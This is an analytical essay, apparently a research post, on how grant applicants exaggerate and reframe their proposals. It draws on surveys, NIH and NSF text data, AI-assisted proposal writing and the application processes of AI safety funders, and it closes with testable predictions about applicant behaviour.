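The UK professor's answer fits the costly-talk model well. If one professor wouldn't believe such a statement, the professors who review it may not believe it either. Writing it could still help an applicant, because reviewers who discount every statement would also discount a modest one. But the professor might also give this answer if reviewers were credulous, or if the professor were mistaken about what helps.

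The interviews can't show how common embellishment is. The Conversation says "several" interviewees talked of "falsehoods", and the most quotable people may not be typical. Chubb, Watermeyer and Wakeling argue in *Fear and loathing in the academy* that academics' attitudes to the demand for impact vary more than accounts of a crisis suggest. The Australian professor doubted that any academic could avoid bluffing or embellishing to get grants without getting into trouble for it. In Flanders, a quarter of applicants said they had never overstated their confidence in a prediction, although that question covers only one kind of embellishment.

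### Fitting the topic to the funder

*How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* (Meirmans, 2024) compared the Netherlands, where 20 to 30% of grant applications succeed, with Switzerland, where 50 to 60% do. In 2018, 57 researchers took part in 12 group sessions. The members of each group shared a country, a broad field (medicine, natural sciences or humanities) and a type of job (permanent or temporary). In 11 sessions, participants typed anonymous answers about how competitive funding affects science, for better or worse, and then commented on one another's answers. These sessions produced 317 written comments from 53 people. The remaining group only talked.

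| Subject | Comments | What researchers wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 61 | Funders ask for breakthroughs but reward safe projects |
| Peer review | 61 | It can improve plans, but panels favor their own fields |
| Funders' agendas | 40 | Money goes to social problems, sometimes at the expense of basic research |
| Collaboration | 29 | Partnerships can help, but some exist only on paper |
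| Time | 28 | Applications take time away from research |
| Questionable practices and misconduct | 27 | Pressure leads to haste and perhaps to fraud |
| Planning | 20 | Applying makes people think ahead, but science is hard to predict |
| Length of grants | 18 | A few years is too short for some of the best work |
| Strategic applications | 18 | Researchers fit topics and methods to what they expect to win |
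| "Sexy" proposals | 15 | Fashionable topics win more easily |

One Swiss natural scientist wrote that every applicant's first question is "What is the right strategy to get the grant?" Others described copying the structure of successful applications. A Dutch medical researcher said scientists sometimes write a large proposal mainly for the income, then spend a small part of the money on the basic research they care about. Participants generally doubted that "sexy" proposals had much scientific value. One said a rush into a fashionable topic can speed up promising work but takes money from everything else.

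Many participants also thought that funders prefer applicants who stay close to what they have already done. An applicant who believes both needs an exciting topic and a safe plan. Some senior Dutch medical researchers described solving this by doing the experiments first and then proposing them. One wrote that an applicant needs to have written two-thirds of the paper before applying. The predictions in such an application are likely to come true, so the applicant's confidence is justified, but the application misleads the reviewer by suggesting that the work has not been done yet.

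The comments on strategic applications describe framing more directly than the word counts do, but they don't separate relabeling research from changing it. The kidney laboratory with the blood protein could describe the same experiments as diabetes research, or it could start doing different experiments on diabetic patients. Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, found evidence of researchers changing their work in interviews with experimental physicists at Australian and German universities. As university budgets shrank, the physicists came to depend on outside money and adapted the content of their research to get it, which affected how good and how innovative the work was. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, distinguishes adapting the research from strategies for acquiring money, strategies for using it and attempts to change where it comes from.

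A physicist who actually moves to a topic the funder likes can describe the new project accurately. The funder has then changed the science without causing any exaggeration, and the application would match the work that followed.

### What the Dutch and Swiss sessions show about competition

Researchers in both the Netherlands and Switzerland described strategic tailoring and fashionable proposals, so neither seems to require success rates as low as the Dutch ones. Meirmans had expected more questionable practices where competition was fiercer, but almost all the complaints about harm from pressure to publish came from junior researchers in Switzerland. One of these researchers mentioned people exaggerating their impact in proposals.

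Competition may still make a difference. Even at Swiss success rates, nearly half of applicants fail, and many of the senior participants had also won European Union grants, so the Swiss weren't competing only at home. Dutch policy also steers research more than Swiss policy does, which could lead applicants to tailor their proposals at any success rate. Laudel found that physicists' strategies differed between Australia and Germany because of funding conditions, and also differed between top scientists and others. A national success rate therefore leaves out much of what applicants respond to.

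The counts of comments are also a poor measure. Meirmans gives the totals for tailoring and "sexy" proposals for both countries combined. Participants could see and answer one another's comments, so one remark may have prompted several more. Even if the totals were separate, a difference of a few comments between countries would mean little with five or six small groups in each.

### What applicants can know about incentives

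Applicants can report what they believed when they wrote a claim, if they remember it and answer honestly, but they know much less about whether the claim helped, because they have only a few wins and losses and advice from colleagues to go on. A Dutch medical scientist in one of Meirmans's sessions admitted that their comments on bad practice came from hearsay. Everyone in a department may believe that reviewers like bold promises because they all heard it from the same people. There is also reason for caution about applicants who say they had no choice but to exaggerate, since blaming the system excuses them.

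The Flemish researchers compared applicants' behavior with their results. They expected people who admitted more questionable practices to report higher success rates, because winning money is the obvious motive, and a pilot survey of 139 people who had served on European Research Council panels had shown a weak trend in that direction. The main survey showed no such trend. People who regularly engaged in at least one practice reported slightly less success, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

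That result is very weak evidence about exaggeration, because the test pooled all the practices. It treated respondents who regularly rushed their reviews of other people's proposals the same as those who regularly oversold their own, although rushing a review doesn't make one's own proposal look better. Respondents also estimated their own success rates, and repeated rejection may lead people to use questionable practices. The survey therefore doesn't contradict the higher odds of funding that the Northwestern group found for promotional proposals. Conix and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could repeat the test for overstated confidence alone.

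Interviews and surveys thus establish only what applicants believe about incentives. Those beliefs still matter because, in Kartik and colleagues' theory, a sender who wrongly thinks the receiver is credulous will inflate claims anyway. Flemish respondents have a low opinion of reviewers. About 62% scored the frequency of getting a non-expert reviewer at 4 or higher. A funder whose reviewers see through exaggeration might reduce it by showing applicants that they do. If its reviewers don't see through it, publishing evidence of that would encourage more exaggeration.

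### Whether the system forces applicants to be dishonest

The year before the survey, Conix, De Block and Vaesen argued in *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices* (2021) that competition for grants makes researchers break their own profession's rules. Of the five values they took from codes of conduct, the two most relevant to exaggeration are accountability, which means making only claims one can justify, and honesty, which includes being open about uncertainty. They also distinguished incentives, which reward researchers for breaking a rule, from forces, which make it impossible to apply without breaking one.

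They argue that demands for accountability force every applicant to make claims they can't sufficiently justify. Funders require timelines, milestones and expected results, but nobody can reliably predict the course of research. Scientists once badly misjudged the importance of Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Even a routine project can fail because the right staff aren't available or the team falls out.

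Conix and colleagues mostly describe incentives for dishonesty. One is the reward for "grantsmanship", the skill of selling a proposal. Because the number of grants is fixed, applicants rewarded for this skill take money from others who are equally good. Another incentive is the pressure to look certain of success. They cite a study by the sociologist Kathia Serrano Velarde of applications to Germany's main research funder, which found that applicants became more concerned with presenting their projects as certain to succeed as the share of applications funded fell. Conix and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had measured most of the practices they list, and that they had engaged in some of them.

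The argument that applicants are forced to overstate their confidence is too strong, because a form can require a prediction without requiring confidence in it. An applicant could call a milestone a best guess and put the chance of reaching it at 60%, which would be honest and justifiable. Fear of losing to someone who sounds surer probably stops most people from doing this, but that is an incentive to overstate rather than a requirement. A quarter of the Flemish applicants said they had never overstated their confidence, which also suggests that refusing is possible, unless many of them were unwilling to admit overstating it.

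Another reply is that reviewers know the conventions of grant writing. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) describes grant writing as "highly codified" and says that newcomers learn it by imitating others, working with experienced applicants or attending workshops. Most reviewers have learned the same code. At least 507 of the 704 people in the Flemish survey had both applied for grants and reviewed them. Such a reviewer presumably reads a four-year timeline as a plan that will change. A junior Dutch natural scientist in Meirmans's sessions took this for granted: "surely no one does exactly what is in the grant, right?" If applicants and reviewers both understand that, neither takes a confident timeline literally, and nobody is deceived.

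This reply is convincing for timelines, which most applicants probably overstate in similar ways, but weaker for claims about impact. A reviewer may know that physicists exaggerate the social benefits of their work and still not know which of two physicists exaggerated more. Correcting for exaggeration also takes expertise and attention, and 70% of the Flemish reviewers admitted to putting too little effort into a review at least sometimes.

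Even when reviewers know that applicants exaggerate, newcomers who answer the form literally are at a disadvantage, because reviewers will discount their modest predictions too. Conix and colleagues make a similar complaint about fairness, which holds whether or not anyone is deceived.

They doubt that removing milestones from the form would help much, because applicants would keep including them to look stronger. They prefer lotteries or an equal basic grant for every researcher, because neither rewards a confident forecast. A less drastic option would be to ask applicants for the probability of reaching each milestone and compare their answers with what happened. Applicants who expected to apply again would then have something to lose by overstating their confidence, at least about results that arrive before the grant ends.

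## What happens when rules, money or writing tools change

Researchers can use sudden changes in funding conditions to test whether applicants respond to incentives, without relying on what applicants say about themselves. If applicants do respond, their proposals should change after the funder does, mostly among those with something to gain or lose. US agencies have used extra money to attract scientists to chosen topics and, since 2025, have screened grants for unwanted words. AI has also made proposals much easier to write.

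### Paying scientists to change topic

The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a topic it has chosen and invites applications on it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these targeted calls to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual work.

A program compared each call with the earlier publications of roughly 140,000 scientists who might have answered it, and scored texts as similar if they often used the same rare terms. Myers found that only about 5 in 10,000 possible pairings of a scientist with a call led to an application. In one version of the analysis in the online appendix, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised that figure by 17.5 per 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top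 percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

Comparing the effects of money and similarity shows how much extra funding it takes to get researchers to change direction. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a one-standard-deviation change takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Such a change is small. The appendix gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Three possible follow-up projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, are a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses.

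Scientists have good reasons to keep working on the same topics. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and skills learned on one problem may be useless on another. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) found that the further researchers move from their past topics, the less successful their publications tend to be, even when an outside shock such as COVID-19 prompted the move.

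The estimate also suggests a limit to relabeling, which probably works only between closely related fields. A large sum attracts scientists less easily from distant fields than from neighboring ones. If scientists could win a targeted grant by redescribing whatever they already do, that distance shouldn't matter. The kidney laboratory could present its blood test as diabetes research, but hardly as research on Zika. Myers's measure can't show whether laboratories in neighboring fields change their work or only relabel it. It compares texts, so a laboratory that changed its experiments could get the same score as one that changed only its description.

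Myers's estimate may overstate what some funders would have to pay to get scientists to change topics. NIH staff told Myers that they often write targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, so scientists may have stayed away because they disliked the topics. The model also assumes that every scientist sees every call. About half of the applications whose results Myers analyzed won funding, compared with 13% of NIH applications in 2025, and scientists who expect to lose an open competition might change topics for less money. The physicists Laudel interviewed changed their research, but they were losing their university money, while the scientists in Myers's data could still apply to the NIH with their own topics.

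### Screening for diversity and climate terms

In February 2025, two NSF officials told NPR (2025) that the agency was searching tens of thousands of grants for hundreds of terms. It wanted to find research that might conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. One neuroendocrinologist, who wanted more people from minority groups in a study, had used two of the listed words, "diverse" and "underrepresented".

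In March 2025 the NIH told staff to review grants before releasing money. If a project did not support DEI activities but its text contained DEI language, staff were to ask for a new version without that language. A federal court struck down the directives in June. In December the NIH introduced a text-analysis tool that reportedly checks for at least 235 terms. Employees told Government Executive (*‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’*, 2026) that nobody had given them the list.

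Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, tracked changes in the text of multi-year NIH grants that need approval each year to continue. Of 5,461 grants whose 2024 summaries contained at least one of the 235 terms, 39.7% had lost every such term a year later. In the previous year, only 4 of 5,242 had lost them all. The loss was most common among grants that continued more than 90 days late, at 54.6%, compared with 27.8% among those that continued on time.

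The editing was more careful than a search and replace. Only 2.4% of summaries that used a listed word solely in another sense, as in "a minority of cells", lost the word. Xie and colleagues could not tell whether scientists, universities or NIH staff made the changes. This limits what we can learn from the numbers about strategic framing, because a scientist who deletes a word at the agency's request doesn't have to guess what the agency wants.

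New applications would be a better test of whether applicants are guessing, but the evidence on them is mostly anecdotal. According to a Reuters report republished by Medthority (2025), some medical researchers removed equity and diversity language on their own to improve their chances, while others said NIH officials had told them to. In late 2024, a team applying to the NSF to study climate and farming in the Midwest included a line about talking to a diverse group of farmers. Such wording was required at the time, but it had become a liability when the program manager read it four months later (Government Executive, 2026).

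Applicants had probably adapted in the opposite direction earlier, by using more of the screened terms. The share of new NIH awards with a screened term rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024, and Xie and colleagues found the same rise within individual scientists' awards. Scientists may have been responding to funders, but the wider culture was changing too.

BMJ Group reports that diversity words in new NIH grants dropped suddenly between October and November 2024, from 11.1 to 5.4 per 1,000 words. The timing is odd, because Trump did not take office until January and the scientists who won the November awards must have written their applications well before the election. Later editing may explain part of the drop. Xie and colleagues found that, among continuing grants the NIH had approved before January 20, 2025, 22.8% of summaries with a screened term had changed, compared with 0.8%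 of the others. The edited text had evidently replaced the original in the public archive. If this also happened with new awards, an award's date doesn't show when its abstract was written.

The evidence for a similar pattern in climate research is weaker. Grist counted 889 NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in 2023 and 148 in 2025, a fall of 83% (the article says 77%). "Extreme weather" became more common over the same period, which suggests that some applicants replaced one phrase with the other. But the NSF also approved fewer climate grants, and the counts don't show how much of the fall came from each cause. One researcher told Government Executive that he uses "climate change" in proposals only when leaving it out would make the evasion obvious.

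### Whether the research changed too

Most of the screened words are not hype, and deleting them can remove information. Xie and colleagues checked this with clinical trials linked to NIH grants. The share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher in trials whose grant titles named Black populations than in the other trials.

Reviewers then compared the 2024 and 2025 summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. Only the wording had changed in 20. An aim or another part of the stated research had also changed in 49, for example from studying a disease in one group to studying it in general. A rewritten aim doesn't prove that the research itself changed, so Xie and colleagues looked for changes in trial registrations, which the NIH's review did not cover.

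| What happened in trial records by September 2026 | Summary stopped naming the group | Summary unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Active trial ended early or was suspended | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Entry criteria stopped naming the group | 15.6% | 4.8% |
| A new trial naming the group was registered | 6.4% | 6.2% |

The trials changed much less than the summaries. The difference in entry criteria could be real, but it was not statistically significant (7 of 45 trial links against 5 of 105). Scientists can't easily redesign a trial that has already recruited patients, so these records would not show an effect on what they propose next. Apparently nobody has counted the applications that researchers withdrew or decided not to submit.

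The recorded termination rate was 38 percentage points higher for grants that named sexual and gender minorities than for other grants of the same type, from the same institute and with the same number of listed terms. Most of these grants may since have been reinstated. Xie and colleagues conclude that officials were targeting the population studied. If so, rewording would not have protected these projects.

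An earlier controversy gives a rough idea of how many scientists change their research as well as their wording. In 2003, members of Congress challenged NIH grants on sexual behavior. The agency reviewed more than 250 grants and canceled none. Xie and colleagues cite a later survey by Joanna Kempner in which about half of the investigators said they had since removed "red flag" words from titles and abstracts, often on the advice of NIH staff. A smaller share, 17%, said they had dropped studies, which is still a large effect given that no grants were canceled.

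The government's list of flagged words seems to have influenced economists even in papers whose text the government did not control. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) examined 28,081 working papers, which economists usually post before journals review them. They compared US universities that depend heavily on federal money with those that depend on it less. After the list became public, the share of papers using flagged words about gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. This was a substantial fall, since only about 11% of all the papers used the words in that way. The fall also extended to papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which suggests caution among economists more than canceled grants.

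About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment. Rohner and colleagues treat this as evidence that research topics changed, but they looked for main questions only in papers that contained a flagged word. An environmental paper that kept its question but dropped the word would therefore also add to the decline. This is less of a problem for gender and race, because 85% of papers on those topics had used a flagged word before 2025, compared with 25% of environmental papers. The result is also fragile, because the decline was half as large and no longer significant when Rohner and colleagues classified economists by their own university instead of their whole team's.

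### The end of UK impact statements

The UK's research councils stopped requiring separate impact statements in 2020, but applicants still had reason to discuss impact in the main part of the proposal. There appears to be no published comparison of applications from before and after the change, so it is unclear whether it affected the embellishment that Chubb and Watermeyer's interviewees had described.

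Comparing applications from before and after the change would help separate two explanations that the interviewees gave together. If the form caused the embellishment, the claims should have mostly disappeared with it, whereas if competition was the cause, theoretical physicists would have kept promising social benefits in the main text. The councils hold both sets of applications and could let researchers count the claims.

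### Proposals written with AI

AI writing tools changed how much work a proposal takes without any funder changing what it rewards. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, by Yifan Qian and colleagues, used about 1,600 confidential NSF proposals and 4,100 NIH ones from two large universities, and the public summaries of more than 130,000 awards. To estimate AI use, the researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, noted how the vocabulary changed, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. From 2023 the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another in which AI had altered roughly 10 to 15% of the sentences.

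The researchers also ranked each abstract's distinctiveness from 0 to 100, based on its average distance in meaning from everything the same agency had funded the year before. Among awards, distinctiveness was about 5 points lower at the NSF and 4 points lower at the NIH when AI use was at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th. The comparison was between proposals by the same person, so the difference can't be explained just by conventional scientists using AI more. Proposals with more AI use were no further from the person's own earlier proposals, but they were closer to what the agency had recently funded. This looks more like framing, or a choice among existing ideas, than a change of field.

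AI's prose style alone does not seem to explain this. When the researchers had AI rewrite the 2021 abstracts, the rewrites were on average as distinctive as the originals. But applicants can also ask AI to fit a project to the agency's priorities, which a plain rewrite doesn't test.

At the NIH, moving from low to high AI use was associated with an increase of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding. The NSF data showed no significant association, although the smaller number of proposals made one harder to detect. The researchers do not call the NIH result causal, because comparing proposals by the same scientist does not account for why the scientist used AI on one and not another. A scientist might write a daring proposal without AI and use AI for a routine one that already matches the agency's priorities, and the routine one might win because it was safer. NIH projects with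 high AI use also published about 5% more papers, but not significantly more highly cited ones. That would fit an agency that favors safe projects, whether or not AI made the proposals more persuasive.

Applicants who used AI moved closer to recently funded work at both the NIH and the NSF, but AI use was associated with more success only at the NIH. Those applying to the NSF may be copying past winners without benefit, or AI users may be accepting the conventional version of an idea that the software offers.

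In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work. The NSF instead holds scientists responsible for accuracy and originality and encourages them to disclose AI use. The NIH rule probably doesn't affect most current uses of AI, since a proposal in which AI altered a tenth of the sentences would be hard to describe as "substantially developed by AI". Because the rule regulates who wrote the text, a scientist who asks AI which of several projects the agency would like best, and then writes the application unaided, might comply and still produce a more conventional proposal.

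### How rewording distorts a funder's records

Deleting a word takes seconds, while a modest change of research topic might take an extra $1 million a year. Because rewording is so easy, even a small expected reward or penalty can cause a lot of it. In the first year or two after a funder changes its preferences, its influence will therefore show mainly in how applicants describe their work. Scientists' quick edits in 2025 are good evidence that they take the agency's power over their money seriously, but weak evidence that the agency can redirect their research.

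A funder that tracks its spending by the text of proposals can easily mistake a change in wording for a change in research. The NIH uses software to sort grants into more than 300 categories by their text, and reports the totals to Congress. Among projects in its minority health category that the NIH continued to fund, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category in 2025, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. In the data that Xie and colleagues analyzed, spending in the category fell by $554 million in a year. Projects that lost the label after such an edit had accounted for $125 million of the earlier total, more than a fifth of the net fall, but the published totals don't distinguish them from research that stopped.

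## How AI safety funders choose, and what the evidence predicts

Many AI safety researchers apply to foundations and small funds, where a few people read short applications and decide which to fund. Most of these funders publish their criteria and describe their procedures. If AI safety applicants respond to incentives as other scientists do, comparing these procedures with those of an NIH panel suggests where applicants are likely to exaggerate.

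### What Coefficient Giving asks for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recommends grants to its partner foundation Good Ventures and to more than 20 other donors. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance (the laws, company policies and international agreements that might make AI safer) included a rough estimate that all philanthropy aimed at preventing AI catastrophes probably totaled less than $200 million in 2024. Every other donor in this field gave far less than Open Philanthropy did.

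The latest version of that call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, closed in January 2026. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, which the funder suggested they spend no more than an hour on. Most applicants rejected at this stage got no feedback. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, and a staff member then investigated the most promising proposals and discussed them with the applicants.

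Coefficient Giving judged applications "holistically" and published no scores or weights. At the first stage it concentrated on the applicant's track record, the applicant's strategic judgment, and the project's theory of change, meaning a plausible account of how the project would make a global catastrophe from transformative AI less likely or less severe. Transformative AI would change civilization at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice about another of the funder's calls.

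Coefficient Giving treated candor as part of strategic judgment. It valued people who "demonstrate reasoning transparency", which means showing how they reached a conclusion and how confident they are in it. It also looked for applicants who could identify the main ways their project might fail or do harm, without listing every conceivable one. In the call, it stated its own view that AI could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example within 15 years, but did not ask applicants for the probability of a catastrophe. It told them that familiarity with its outlook would probably improve their odds, but that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff.

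Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical AI safety offered about $40 million. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. Of the 21 research topics listed, eight had a star to mark the funder's favorites, and three had a dagger to mark a high bar. Two of the daggered topics were conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to making superintelligent systems safe. Applicants might have to connect their proposals to the funder's motivations, chiefly the fear of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. Open Philanthropy called this kind of misalignment "speculative" and its reasons for expecting it "plausible (but not conclusive)".

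In a 2026 call on global health and transformative AI, Coefficient Giving required applicants to explain clearly how their work would lead to impact, but said it did not expect them to quantify that impact.

### Funds with several judges

At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a lead investigator assesses each application and scores it from −5 to +5, according to *Our grantmaking process*. Other fund managers can then add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. The fund's team has also made grants under the Long-Term Future Fund, which has used the same scale.

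The AI Risk Mitigation Fund also looks for a theory of change and a track record. If success would be valuable enough, it will support projects that are likely to fail, so applicants don't have to present success as certain. The fund tries to avoid people who might commit academic fraud, and says it wants to promote "high-integrity behavior". It lists no question about the probability of catastrophe, and its grantmakers disagree about which dangers matter and when they might arise.

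The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes recommendations for donors, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. Its group of assessors, called recommenders, changes regularly. They use the donors' priorities as guidance but don't have to follow them. SFF assigned six recommenders to its main track.

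The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how recommenders' opinions become grants. Each recommender states how valuable additional money would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. For example, a recommender might value the first $100,000 for a project highly and the next $100,000 much less. Recommenders revise these values as they discuss the applications. The donor separately decides how much to rely on each recommender, and software simulates the resulting allocations.

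Lightcone Commons, a newer platform from the organization that helped build SFF's software, uses a similar method for a wider group of donors. Its *Apply for funding* lists four required sections, covering the work, the use of the money, the people involved and logistical details. None is for an estimate of AI risk. The platform's founders write that applicants are "incentivized to pitch themselves aggressively", and that this often makes evaluation adversarial. Evaluators also have an incentive to promote themselves, because they receive 2% of the money that donors allocate to them.

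Lightcone Commons also takes in applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and from Manifund, a website where people post proposals publicly and donors choose among them. Rivals, critics and former colleagues can read a public proposal and object to exaggerated claims, which they can't do when a proposal is confidential.

### Government money

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has supported outside research in several ways. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), an earlier copy of the technical call, refers applicants to three: grants for systemic AI safety, an academic engagement program, and bounties for new tests of AI models and for software that lets models act as agents. A bounty normally pays for finished work, so researchers have less room to inflate their forecasts than they do when applying for a grant.

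The Laude Institute's Moonshots program in the US takes a different approach. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the NSF is putting $17.25 million into the program, alongside money from the technology industry. Its work is related to AI safety but not specifically about it, and its topics include retraining workers. A committee picks eight teams and gives each $250,000 to develop its project for six months before they compete for $10 million. The program also includes a demo day. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the program, compares it to a startup accelerator. The judges can inspect six months of work as well as promises, but a demo day also rewards people who present well.

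### Comparison with an NIH panel

| Feature | NIH panel | AI safety funders | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of funders | One very large agency with 27 institutes | One dominant foundation and several smaller funders | Applicants have reason to learn the dominant funder's views |
| Readers' expertise | Scientists who work in the area | Staff or recommenders who cover many topics, sometimes with outside advisers | Readers may find technical claims harder to discount |
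| Repeated dealings | Applicants return, but a panel scores each application | The same staff member may handle a renewal | Applicants who exaggerate have more to lose |
| References | Reviewers rely mainly on the written application | Staff talk to applicants and may consult outsiders | Claims about people and past work are riskier to inflate |
| Checkable claims | Methods and earlier data, but not future importance | Past output, but rarely the effect on risk | Claims about reducing risk are safer to inflate |
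| Funder's beliefs | The disease exists and matters | An AI catastrophe is plausible | Arguing that the danger exists gains little |

Relying on one funder could either encourage or discourage exaggeration. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. An organization in this position has a strong reason to please its funder, but would also lose a lot if caught exaggerating.

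Having several funders may give applicants less independence than it seems, because the funders' wealth is linked. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, are both heavily invested in AI. If AI companies crashed, applicants might lose several of their alternatives at once.

Repeated dealings with the same funder are probably the strongest safeguard against hype. Coefficient Giving typically funds a grantee for one or two years at first, then considers renewal once it has more evidence of success. It also tells past grantees to go straight to the staff member who handled their last grant. A grantee who promised a working test within a year and delivered nothing would have to explain why. This safeguard does little to check claims about catastrophe, since a grantee who promised to make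 human extinction less likely could say the same thing at every renewal.

Evidence from other fields, combined with these differences, suggests six predictions. All are inferences, and some have much weaker support than others.

### Prediction 1: Applicants exaggerate impact more than danger

Suppose a funder believes there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and values each project by how much it would lower that chance. A project that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk lowers the chance by 0.001 percentage points. If an applicant persuades the funder that the danger is really 20%, the project's value doubles, but so does the value of every rival project aimed at the same danger, so their ranking stays the same. If the applicant instead persuades the funder that the project would remove twice as large a share of the risk, only that project's value doubles, and it moves up relative to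 its rivals.

This prediction rests partly on costly-talk theory, in which people exaggerate most where they gain the most and lose the least by it. It also fits what applicants elsewhere admit. Overstated confidence in a proposal's predictions was the most common questionable practice in the Flemish survey, and the British and Australian academics described inventing future benefits rather than problems.

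The argument fails when applicants work on different dangers. Someone who studies AI-designed pathogens gains if the funder comes to think these are more likely than a loss of control over AI. The argument is also weaker if the number of grants isn't fixed. Coefficient Giving said it would support anything above its general bar, so a higher estimate of the danger could lift many projects over that bar. But its staff have studied the danger for years and are unlikely to change their estimate because of a 300-word application.

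A discussion among AI safety researchers offers slight support. In a reply to *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), a researcher who posts as Buck criticized work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain AI models by analyzing their internal workings. Buck wished that people in the field had been "much more careful" in claiming progress toward ambitious goals. This is one person's opinion of one field, and it is about claims of progress in general rather than grant applications.

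Researchers could test the prediction with an anonymous survey that asks applicants what they believe about the danger and about their own project. The prediction is wrong if applications overstate the danger at least as much as they overstate the project's impact.

### Prediction 2: Stated views bunch around the funder's

Applicants can easily learn what Coefficient Giving thinks. The earlier version of its governance call recommends background reading, including an essay arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover. If applicants expect the funder to prefer views near its own, the bunching model implies that the most worried will understate their fears and the least worried will exaggerate theirs. Because applicants aren't asked for a number, these changes would probably appear more in phrases such as "plausible within 15 years" than in percentages.

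The support is mostly theoretical. In the closest data, NIH and NSF proposals written with AI resembled recently funded work more than the same scientists' other proposals did. This finding is about projects and doesn't cover beliefs about risk.

Bunching should also depend on how a funder combines opinions. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an application with scores of 5, 0 and 0 averages 1.7 and fails, while one with scores of 3, 3 and 4 averages 3.3 and passes, so applicants do best by satisfying everyone. Under SFF's method, one enthusiastic recommender whom the donor trusts may be enough. SFF's applicants also know less about whom they need to persuade, because the recommenders change and some stay anonymous. The views these applicants state should therefore vary more than those of Coefficient Giving's applicants.

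Applications to one funder could look alike just because people apply where they already agree. A fair test would compare what applicants tell the funder with what they say anonymously. If their views vary as much in applications as they do anonymously, the prediction is wrong. If the probabilities they give the funder vary only half as much as those they give anonymously, the simple model implies that the funder's view influences what they write as much as their own belief does.

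### Prediction 3: Applicants stress different dangers to different funders

Funders of AI work describe the problem in very different ways. Coefficient Giving's governance call is about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and excludes work without major relevance to such risks. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* warns that computing power, talent and decision-making are becoming too centralized. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, backed by ten philanthropies, also offers $10 million, but its aim is for workers, artists, students and teachers to shape how AI affects them.

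A team building software that flags suspicious actions by AI agents could describe it differently to three funders, and all three descriptions might be true. It could tell Coefficient Giving that the software would catch misaligned systems, the Foresight Institute that anyone could run it without relying on a large AI company, and Humanity AI that workers could use it to check the systems that assign their shifts.

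Some US scientists have already removed diversity language from medical research proposals to improve their chances of funding, and others apparently replaced "climate change" with "extreme weather". Lightcone Commons describes reframing a project for each funder as a normal part of applying for grants and presents its own platform as a remedy.

Shared applications should weaken the effect. A proposal on Lightcone Commons is visible to all the platform's donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it allows only one application per round. It evaluates each eligible main-round application in all three tracks (Main, Freedom and Fairness), according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. SFF applicants might therefore name several dangers instead of choosing one.

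Comparing applications that the same team sent to different funders at about the same time would test the prediction. If the same danger is equally prominent in all of them, the prediction is wrong.

### Prediction 4: Wording follows the call

Some promotional words followed similar trends in NIH calls and funded applications, but the counts couldn't show who had copied whom. AI safety calls would allow a better test because they have distinctive terms and known dates. For instance, Open Philanthropy's technical call has a starred topic called "encoded reasoning", meaning that AI models hide meaning in ordinary-looking text. If applicants copy the wording of calls, such terms should become more common in applications to that call, but not in the same researchers' applications elsewhere.

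Some of this would be compliance, because Open Philanthropy warned applicants that they might have to link their work to its motivations. Some would come from applicants actually changing topics. A biologist who switches topics may need a new laboratory, while a machine-learning researcher may need little more than new code and computing time. Applicants might therefore move toward starred topics more readily than NIH scientists move toward targeted calls.

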